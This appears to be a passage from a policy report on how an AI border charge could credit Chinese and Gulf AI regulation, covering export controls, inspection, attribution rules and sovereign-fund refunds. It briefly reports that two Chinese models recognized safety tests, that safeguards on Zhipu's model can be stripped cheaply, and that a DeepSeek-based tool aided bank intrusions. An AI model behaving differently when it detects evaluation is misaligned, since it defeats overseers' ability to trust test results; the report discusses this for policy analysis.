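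Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft controls would add a licensing system and restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. But the ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua that the controls would not apply to foreign customers who use a restricted model through an API, an app or online software. These are almost exactly the purchases that an importing country's border charge would cover.

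Open-weight models would also pass the export controls easily. The controls exclude technology that is already public, and companies that publish their AI technology in future would get an automatic license. China wants foreign developers to build on its open models, so its export policy supports the wide release that makes those models hard to control.

Beijing might still choose to keep its best models at home. The commerce ministry discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to a July Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). If China kept a model at home, there would be no import to charge, and its other AI exports would be no safer.

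Chinese legal experts proposed a more promising approach at a meeting in May: basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, more advanced ones would go through a security review, and developers would keep the most sensitive models private or inside China. The security review could make models safer for foreign users too, if it tested for more than threats to China. This is only a proposal, although an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of it.

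### Who could inspect a Chinese developer?

The last requirement is that the importing country must be able to check compliance. It can read the laws and find out which services have filed, since apps must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number. But a filing number doesn't show how the model performed in its assessment.

Chinese inspectors know more but can't freely share it. Article 19 of the generative AI measures requires them to keep confidential any state secrets, trade secrets and personal information they learn. China's Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A foreign tax office or safety regulator might not count as law enforcement, but few Chinese companies would want to hand over data without asking Chinese officials first.

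A visit by foreign inspectors looks unlikely while the United States and China both treat advanced AI as a national security issue. An evaluator that both governments trust is probably the most realistic option, but it would still need Beijing's consent.

The importing country can do much of the testing of open-weight models itself. It can download a model, run thousands of tests on its own computers and keep the questions secret. It doesn't need permission from the developer or from Beijing. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so they are easier to examine this way than the leading American ones, whose weights are private. The tests would miss any filters that the developer adds to its own online service, so officials should test that service separately.

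In Gray Swan's tests, a model's country of origin did not reliably predict its behavior. The strongest warning about Chinese models concerns hacking. NIST identified Zhipu's newest model as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which published a joint report with the House committee on China in November. In September, an American developer had found that Zhipu's model could build complete software attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

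Good safeguards could ordinarily move such a capable model to a lower risk band. But the committees report that anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. If so, officials should give little weight to how well the original version refuses harmful requests.

The report's two Republican chairs want American companies to stop depending on Chinese models, and some of their evidence comes from classified briefings that outsiders can't check. An importing country should repeat the important tests itself. It should also take seriously the committees' warning that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave, especially since researchers have found two Chinese models recognizing safety tests.

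### Keeping content control out of the credit

A Chinese developer could reasonably claim to face stricter rules than most foreign rivals. It might spend a lot on filters, test questions and staff to monitor its service. But some of this work protects the Communist Party from criticism, which does nothing for customers in the importing country. They may be worse off if the exported model avoids political subjects.

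Splitting the cost would be difficult. Suppose a developer wants credit for $3 million of compliance spending, and officials divide it according to the minimum numbers of test questions. Three of the 31 risks are plainly political: subverting state power, harming national security or the national image, and separatism. They account for 150 of the 1,130 questions assigned to particular risks, so officials would exclude about $400,000. If officials excluded the whole group of risks concerning socialist values, they would exclude about $1.1 million. But that group also includes terrorism, violence and ethnic hatred, which the importing country wants models to avoid.

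The phrase "false and harmful information" is also ambiguous. It could mean a faked video of a bank director or an accurate news report that embarrasses a politician. Officials setting the credit would have to know how Chinese regulators apply the phrase before deciding what a filter against it is worth.

Basing the charge on measured harm avoids most of these problems. The charge falls if a filter makes the exported service less useful to fraudsters, but not for filtering out criticism of the government, however much that cost.

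When officials rely on the foreign rules instead, they can limit each credit to the type of harm the rule addresses. A rule against political speech addresses neither cyberattacks nor catastrophic accidents, so it would earn no credit, however strict it was.

An importing country should apply this principle to other countries' rules too. The EU's AI Act, for instance, includes copyright duties that do nothing to prevent cyberattacks. Applying the principle only to China's rules would look like discrimination, and China could fairly object.

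### A Western product built on a Chinese model

Airbnb, the short-term rental company, told the House committees that it runs customized versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Another summarizes roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. Airbnb has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and has paid none. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no claim in the parts of the House report it reviewed that the companies had broken any law.

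Airbnb's use of Qwen involves no purchase from abroad, so a US border charge would have to fall on Airbnb as the company that deploys the model. Officials couldn't base the charge on payments to Alibaba, because there are none, but they could base it on use. If each exchange with Airbnb's assistant caused a tenth of a cent of expected harm, mostly through bad advice and leaked data, the charge for 80,000 exchanges a day would be about $29,000 a year.

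Should Alibaba's compliance with Chinese rules lower that bill? If Alibaba filtered dangerous material out of the training data or removed a backdoor, the weights Airbnb downloaded are probably safer too. But the download doesn't include the keyword filters, monitoring staff or power to suspend abusive users that are part of Alibaba's own service. Fine-tuning, or further training on a company's own data, can also unintentionally weaken a model's refusals.

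The Chinese rules give little support for treating a modified model as already checked. Under the standard, developers should reassess a model after an important update. The simpler local registration is for applications that call a filed model directly, but Airbnb has changed the model. By the same logic, an importing country could let an unmodified copy keep the original's risk band but require new evidence for a substantially modified one. Alibaba's filing would be weak evidence about the original model and wouldn't justify a credit for Airbnb.

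How a company uses the model may matter more than who trained it. A booking assistant with access to a few customer records can do only limited damage. Cursor, Anysphere's coding platform and another of the committees' examples, can change software that many other people rely on. In a more dangerous case, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, reportedly using a Chinese penetration-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attack could still have happened if DeepSeek had followed every Chinese filing rule.

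Testing each product separately could be impractical. The food delivery company DoorDash told the committees it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, or at least $125,000 in all. If a thorough safety test cost $100,000, testing one version from each family would cost $2.5 million. It would be more sensible to give low-risk products a default value based on the type of use, and to individually test coding agents and other systems that can do serious damage.

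DoorDash also estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months. If an importing country finds a new danger in a Chinese model, it should therefore give companies notice before raising the charge, unless the danger is serious enough that they must stop using the model at once.

A company can also download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into another product without saying where it came from, as the committees point out. An importing country could borrow China's disclosure rule and require companies to name the model behind each AI product. Officials would then know which products to examine if they found a backdoor in a particular version of Qwen.

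Some new Chinese licenses may also help, because they require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements with the developer. An importing country could ask those users to obtain the developer's test results as part of the agreement. This wouldn't cover smaller companies or anyone who ignores the license.

### The likely result for each route

A Chinese developer would get no deduction for taxes paid at home because China has no AI risk tax. Fines for breaking a safety rule don't qualify, and neither do damages. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that damages for AI software depend on fault. A developer that took reasonable care would therefore pay nothing for the harm that remained.

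This would change if China adopted a compulsory tax on expected harm that covered exports as well as domestic services. Such a tax is conceivable, since China already has a carbon market that the EU recognizes for deductions. The importing country would still have to subtract any compensation for the tax. The House committees report that state investment funds and subsidized computing support leading Chinese developers, so the importing country would have to find out whether any of this support was tied to the tax.

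Measured risk is the most promising route. With the risk bands from the earlier example, a Chinese developer would owe between $10 million and $40 million, the same as an American developer whose home jurisdiction had no risk tax. A Chinese developer that published its weights or let outsiders test its online service could benefit without any change in Chinese law. If China let approved evaluators see closed models and internal test records, more developers could prove that they belonged in a lower band.

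China's rules would probably fail an equivalence determination today. To pass, rules must cover exported services and be possible to check, and China's clearly fail the first requirement and mostly fail the second. An unmeasured Chinese model would keep the highest default value, so its developer would owe the full $40 million.

The most useful change would be to amend Article 2 so that the safety duties, but not the political ones, also cover services sold abroad. Together with an agreement on outside checks, this could bring China to the middle level of the earlier scale and lower the charge to $35 million. To lower it to $27.5 million, China would also have to regulate internal use, require independent evaluation and add binding rules on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

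China already has much of the regulatory system this would require. Adding severe dangers to the filing standard, with a separate pass mark for each, would be a fairly small legal step. Protecting foreign customers would be a bigger one, because Chinese AI law has so far done little for them. The comprehensive law that Beijing now promises is the obvious place to do both, and an importing country that published its criteria early might have some influence on the draft.

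## Would the Gulf states' rules earn a credit?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar have hardly any binding rules on the safety of AI models, so none of them would pass an equivalence determination today. They matter for a border charge mainly because American companies run models in their data centers. An importing country would have to decide whose rules count when several countries are involved in supplying a model.

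### Models and data centers

Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body, develops the open-weight Falcon models. The city's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence develops K2, which is unrelated to the Chinese Kimi K2. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM began at the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) and now belongs to HUMAIN, a company owned by the country's sovereign wealth fund. Qatar has a smaller Arabic model, Fanar. None of these is among the world's most capable models, so they would probably fall in the lower risk bands.

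The foreign models that run in the Gulf are more powerful. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its UAE data centers offered models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own. HUMAIN has agreed to deploy xAI's Grok in Saudi Arabia.

Much of the planned computing capacity doesn't exist yet. A Saudi minister said in 2026 that the country's total data center capacity had grown from under 80 megawatts to more than 440, according to the communications ministry, MCIT. HUMAIN alone aims to have 1.9 gigawatts for AI by 2030. Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that Nvidia would ship 18,000 advanced chips to the Saudi wealth fund, the first of several hundred thousand over five years. Amazon's cloud division planned to open its first Saudi cloud region in December 2026 and to provide up to 50 megawatts with HUMAIN by 2028, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region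 in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026).

The UAE has the largest plan, a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that it announced with the United States in May 2025. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. In Qatar, a state-owned AI company and the investment firm Brookfield announced a $20 billion project in December 2025.

### Laws, drafts and principles

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Main subject |
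|---|---|---|
| UAE decree-law on AI in federal entities | Binding, new | Government use of AI |
| UAE AI charter | Principles | Ethics |
| Regulation 10, Dubai financial center | Binding since 2023 | Personal data in autonomous systems |
| Changes to Regulation 10 and a new Regulation 11 | Apparently still proposals | Safety, outside certificates |
| Saudi Personal Data Protection Law | Binding | Personal data |
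| Saudi Responsible AI Policy | Apparently still a draft | Registration, testing, audits |
| Saudi AI risk framework | Guidance since July 2026 | Risk management |
| Saudi Global AI Hub Law | Draft since April 2025 | Data centers under foreign law |
| Qatar Central Bank's AI guideline | Applies to licensed financial firms since 2024 | AI in finance |

The UAE's newest binding rule is a decree-law that the local press reported on December 8, 2026. Al Amir reports in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* that federal bodies must classify the risks of an AI system before and while they use it, and must tell people when AI played a substantive part in a decision that affects them legally. TAG 91.1 reports in *UAE issues law regulating use of AI in federal entities* that the law also covers outsiders who carry out government tasks. A developer that runs a service for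 a ministry may therefore have to follow the law there, but could ignore it when selling a chatbot to customers in Japan.

The United Arab Emirates has no dedicated AI law in force for private developers, according to the law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates*. The country's 2024 AI charter lists 12 ethical principles, but Latham & Watkins describes it as non-binding.

The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a free zone with its own commercial laws, has gone further. Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) explains that Regulation 10 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that process personal data. Companies must tell users how such a system works, keep a register of its uses, and be able to show when it calls for human intervention. A company could probably comply even if its chatbot explained how to attack a hospital's computers, as long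 as the chatbot handled its user's data properly.

The zone proposed changes in mid-2026 that would add "safety" to the regulation's design principles, including attention to physical harm. Hadef & Partners' *AI and data privacy* notes that a new Regulation 11 might also let Dubai accept outside certificates as equivalent to its own. But an importing country shouldn't credit a certificate merely because Dubai accepts it, or developers would look for the easiest certificate that Dubai recognizes.

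Saudi Arabia has produced many documents this year but no AI statute. An SDAIA adviser counts more than 12 governance tools, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تطور أكثر من 12 أداة للحوكمة وتنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). But CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* treats SDAIA's guidelines as non-binding unless an enforceable law gives them force. The binding laws cover personal data, cybersecurity and particular industries.

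The headline of Elshaeri (2026), *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework*, suggests a firmer regime than the framework provides. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026) lists the framework as non-binding, though likely to influence later rules. The framework asks organizations to score each risk by probability and impact, which can hide rare disasters. If both scores run from 1 to 5 and the framework multiplies them, a nearly impossible catastrophe gets the same score of 5 as a nearly certain nuisance. Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI Risk Management Framework means for organisations* says SDAIA wrote the framework after reviewing local AI use and rules, comparing foreign frameworks, holding expert workshops and studying users' needs, none of which involved testing a model.

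The draft Responsible AI Policy is much closer to what an importing country wants. Private companies that develop, operate or deploy AI would have to register and renew their certificates yearly, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation*. Compliance would become mandatory first for large companies and high-risk sectors. SDAIA would sort systems into four risk tiers and respond to incident reports, and developers would have to design for safety and embed watermarks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation*. The draft also includes a testing requirement, which Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in Responsible AI Policy* lists as still in consultation.

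### The seven requirements

The table applies the seven-part test to the two countries with the most material. Qatar would fail for similar reasons, since it appears to have no general AI statute.

| Requirement | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| The rules bind in law | Only on government use and personal data | Only general laws, because the AI policy is a draft |
| They cover the most capable models | No | No, though the draft sorts systems by risk |
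| They address severe harm | No | Not in binding AI rules |
| They require independent evaluation | No, though Dubai's financial center plans certification | No, though the draft includes audits |
| Regulators use the penalties | No record on AI safety | No record on AI safety |
| They apply to exported services and internal use | No | No, but the draft might cover some exports |
| The importing country can check | Only published documents | Only published documents |

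The Saudi draft could cover exported AI services better than China's rules do. It applies to anyone who develops, uses or publishes AI applications in Saudi Arabia. Read literally, that includes a developer in Riyadh whose customers all live abroad. But the draft's phrase "applications or solutions" may not include the underlying model, and a final policy would still need penalties that a regulator can impose.

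The regulators' independence is another weak point. In June 2026 the UAE announced a federal authority for AI and data that reports to the Cabinet, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). The minister who leads it is also responsible for developing the digital economy. Abu Dhabi's AI council likewise both writes rules and promotes the emirate as a technology hub, according to Chambers and Partners' *Building the world's first AI-native government*. When Abu Dhabi set up the council in 2024, it appointed Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed as chairman. He also chaired G42, the emirate's main AI company.

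An importing country should ask the regulator for a case in which it acted against a state-owned company. It need not reject a regulator for promoting the industry it oversees, since many regulators do.

### Duties owed to Washington or to a supplier

The strictest duties on Gulf data centers come from the United States, which has required licenses to export advanced AI chips to the region. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and HUMAIN each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, on condition that they meet security and reporting requirements. These requirements probably resemble those of the department's 2024 program for approving trusted foreign data centers, under which operators must secure their buildings and networks, screen customers, report regularly and accept inspections.

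In its 2025 agreement with the United States on the Abu Dhabi campus, the UAE government also promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of chips.

Companies add a third layer by contract. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two companies signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite the name, it binds the companies, which negotiated it in consultation with both governments. It covers security, trade controls and responsible AI, and Microsoft said at the time that it could seek penalties through arbitration in London.

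An importing country shouldn't mind that a developer owes a duty to Washington or Microsoft instead of its own government. A data center that would lose its chips after a breach has a stronger reason to comply than one facing a small fine. Strict customer screening could also keep out some criminals, and good security makes it harder to steal a model and strip out its safeguards.

But these duties mostly govern where the chips are and who uses them. A data center could meet all of them while serving a model that nobody had tested for whether it could help someone make biological weapons. The duties should therefore earn credit only for the kinds of harm they reduce. Suppose theft of the model accounts for 50 cents of the $8 of expected harm per $100 of sales in the earlier example, and strict security halves that amount. The border charge on $500 million of sales should then fall by $1.25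 million, from $40 million to $38.75 million.

A larger credit, given for the export license conditions themselves, would let a developer lower its bill by moving a model from Texas to Abu Dhabi without making it any safer. A data center in Texas needs no export license, so a developer serving the same model from there has no license conditions to show. A reduction for measured security avoids this problem, because a well-guarded site in Texas would earn it too.

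The duties can also disappear quickly. In May 2025 the United States withdrew a broader chip export rule it had issued four months earlier. A future administration could relax license conditions in return for investment or oil. Microsoft could forgive a breach by G42, a company it partly owns, and people harmed by AI in the importing country are not parties to the contract.

The Microsoft agreement could still help G42 apply for a credit as an individual developer. Officials would need to read the full text, receive notice of any change or waiver, and see evidence of compliance from an evaluator that neither company controls. The agreement would not be evidence about other developers in the UAE.

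### Developed here, trained there, served from a third country

K2 Think, a reasoning model that the Abu Dhabi university and G42 released in September 2025, shows how hard it can be to assign a model a nationality. The university has laboratories in Abu Dhabi and California. The model was built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran on chips from the American company Cerebras. A later version uses a base model that the university trained itself. Falcon's developers trained one of their largest early models on Amazon's cloud, so even a model from Abu Dhabi may not clearly have been trained there.

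An importing country could attribute a model to its developer's country, the place where it was trained or the place where it is served. Suppose officials haven't measured the model in the example. The developer's country meets all seven requirements, the place of training meets none, and the place of serving earns the middle level of credit. On the invented scale from the equivalence test, the choice of attribution rule changes the bill by up to $12.5 million.

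| Attribution rule | Border charge | How a developer could exploit the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's country | $27.5 million | Register a company in a credited country and transfer the model to it |
| Place of training | $40 million | Run a short final stage of training in a credited country |
| Place of serving | $35 million | Send requests from the importing country to servers in a credited country |

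Attribution by developer has a clear advantage because a single company usually makes the main safety decisions, but registering a company is cheap. The data protection law of Dubai's financial center applies to companies incorporated there even when they process data elsewhere, according to Baker McKenzie's *Dubai International Financial Centre updates data protection law*. A safety law with the same reach would be valuable because it would cover the developer's work abroad, but it would also let a developer acquire the center's rules just by incorporating there.

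A UAE decree-law reported in November lets firms in financial free zones serve customers on the mainland (Jain, 2026, *UAE eases rules for financial free zones to do business on mainland*). If this extends to AI companies, choosing a zone's rules may become more attractive, because they could do so without giving up the local market. An importing country should therefore look for the parent company and the staff who decide when a model is safe to release, and ignore the registered address.

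The place of training is harder to fake, because large training runs need large data centers. But developers can split the work between countries, for example by doing 95% of the computing in a country without rules and the last 5% in one with strict rules. The whole model then earns the credit if officials look at where training finished. If they look instead at where most of the computing took place, they ignore the later stages, which largely determine whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

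Serving is the easiest stage to relocate. A developer can redirect requests from one country to another within minutes, and customers may notice only a short delay. But the place of serving matters for some safeguards, because operators there may screen customers, filter answers and cut off abusers.

Attribution is a problem only for safety standards, not for deducting taxes, because a qualifying payment counts wherever the developer made it. If the developer's country collected $10 million on these sales, the place of training $8 million and the place of serving $5 million, the importing country would deduct all $23 million from its $40 million charge and collect the remaining $17 million.

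For standards, the importing country could start by asking whether the rules of the developer's country apply abroad. If they bind the developer wherever it trains and serves the model, the charge is $27.5 million and the other two countries don't matter. If they apply only within its borders, the training took place under no rules, and the charge should be $40 million. A Gulf government with strict hosting rules could still earn a reduction for the harms those rules can prevent, such as customers' cyberattacks, but not for training it didn't supervise.

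### A data center under foreign law

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would allow foreign law to apply inside data centers in the country. The Saudi communications regulator published the draft on April 14, 2025, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). The law would create three kinds of hubs. In a private hub, a foreign government would use a data center for its own purposes. In an extended hub, a company would run a data center under an agreement with a foreign government. In a virtual hub, a commercial provider would host customers' data under the law of a foreign country that Saudi Arabia had approved.

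The draft has not become law, and CMS points out that it would not regulate AI models despite its title. It builds on the idea of a data embassy, a data center in one country under another's legal control. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the idea to a 2017 agreement that let Estonia keep government data in Luxembourg. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* presents the Saudi version partly as a way to attract investment. Analysts told Computer Weekly that it could also help Saudi Arabia obtain American chips, because foreign operators would keep legal control of their systems.

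Backing up a government's records is much simpler than serving a powerful AI model to the public. Suppose an American developer serves its model from a virtual hub near Riyadh, and the hub's contract names the law of a European country. If the credit depends on the hub's location, the developer is treated as operating under Saudi rules, although Saudi officials may have little authority inside the hub. If the credit depends on the law named in the contract, the developer could save $12.5 million a year by naming a country with strict AI rules, without moving any servers, staff or its registered office.

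The named law might not regulate the model. European data protection law could govern the customers' files while European AI law didn't apply, because the AI law's duties depend largely on whether the developer sells the model in the EU. The European regulator might also lack the right to enter the building, so the hub could have strict rules without anyone inspecting whether it follows them.

An importing country should credit the foreign law only if three conditions are met. The law's AI safety duties must expressly cover the hub. The foreign regulator must have the power to inspect the hub and must use it. Saudi Arabia must have agreed to let the inspectors in and help enforce their orders. A private hub under a treaty between two governments might meet these conditions. A virtual hub, where a customer picks the law from a list, probably wouldn't.

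Even then, the credit would cover only the stage that takes place in the hub. Rules on serving a model in Riyadh, for example, don't govern how its developer trained it in Texas.

### A tax that comes back as investment

The Gulf states have low taxes and large sovereign funds. The UAE taxes most corporate profits at 9% and Qatar at 10%, and neither taxes AI risk. A border credit would give them a reason to start taxing it. The global minimum tax created a similar incentive, and both countries responded by introducing their own 15% minimum tax for large multinationals from 2025.

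The UAE announced its minimum tax together with plans for refundable credits for research and skilled jobs. A government could return the money from an AI risk tax through similar credits. Saudi Arabia already seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity and capital, according to Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026).

Suppose the developer in the example moves to a Gulf state that charges $1 of tax per $1 of expected harm. The developer pays $400 million on its worldwide sales, of which $40 million relates to the importing country. A sovereign fund then gives it $400 million.

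| What the developer gets back | Credit | Border charge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $40 million | None |
| A $400 million grant that officials discover | None | $40 million |
| A $400 million grant that officials miss | $40 million | None |
| $400 million for shares worth $400 million | $40 million | None |
| $400 million for shares worth $300 million | $30 million | $10 million |

If the developer gets the whole tax back as a grant, its credit falls to zero. But if officials miss the grant, the developer pays nothing for its risk in either country, and competitors have a strong reason to follow it to the Gulf.

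An investment is harder to judge than a grant because the fund gets something in return. If the fund pays a fair price, the developer has sold part of itself and received no compensation for the tax. If the fund overpays by $100 million, that amount is a subsidy, and a tenth of it relates to sales in the importing country. Nobody can value a private AI company to within $100 million, so officials would need a simpler test. The test in the World Trade Organization's subsidy agreement, which covers goods, is whether a government's investment is consistent with the usual practice of private investors. An importing country could accept the price as fair if independent investors bought a substantial share of the same funding round on the same terms.

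That test would often work for stakes in American developers. Qatar's wealth fund has invested in Anthropic, and Abu Dhabi's MGX in OpenAI, both alongside private investors. The test works badly for companies like HUMAIN. If the state owns the whole company, a risk tax moves money from one part of the state to another, even without a refund. The state's wealth fund could later replace the money and call it ordinary expansion capital.

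Refusing all credit to state-owned developers would be unfair, since their managers may still try to keep the tax bill down. The importing country could instead presume that new state capital provided within, say, three years of a tax payment compensates the developer for the tax. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that the money came on terms a private lender would have offered and paid for something specific, such as a new data center.

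How the fund returns the tax also affects safety. The safeguard described earlier costs $100 million a year and halves the harm worldwide. If the fund returns exactly what the developer paid, the safeguard saves the developer nothing at home and only $20 million at the border, so the developer won't install it. If the fund instead pays a fixed $400 million whatever the tax bill, the developer will install the safeguard, because it saves $200 million in tax as well as the $20 million at the border. The fixed grant still deserves no credit, because it would encourage developers to move to the Gulf. Even without a credit, though, the developer would owe only $20 million at the border for the safer model.

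### The likely result for each route

No Gulf state has a risk tax, so Gulf developers have nothing to deduct today. If a Gulf state introduced one, the deduction would need closer checks than in most countries, because the state owns or finances so much of the industry.

An importing country can already base its charge on the measured risk of Gulf models, because it can test Falcon and K2 itself, as it can China's open-weight models. If they fall in the low risk band, the charge on $500 million of sales would be $10 million, a quarter of the amount for an unmeasured model. An American model served from the Gulf should get the same result as it would if served from Texas, apart from any difference in security or customer screening.

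The Gulf regimes would fail an equivalence determination, so the full $40 million charge would apply to an unmeasured model. Saudi Arabia is probably closest to earning a partial credit. It would have to make the Responsible AI Policy binding with real penalties, state that the policy covers models sold abroad, and let outsiders check compliance. After some enforcement, these changes could lower the charge to $35 million. Lowering it to $27.5 million would also require independent evaluation and rules on severe dangers and internal use. The UAE would need a new law for private developers, since its decree-law covers only work for the government.

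Gulf governments own or finance many of the data centers in their countries, so they could also do something most other governments can't, which is to require safety tests from every developer that wants electricity and chips there, including American ones. They could impose this requirement by contract much sooner than by statute. To earn a credit, a government would have to publish the contract terms and make them binding in law, because it might otherwise waive them for its biggest tenant if it were eager to fill a five-gigawatt campus.
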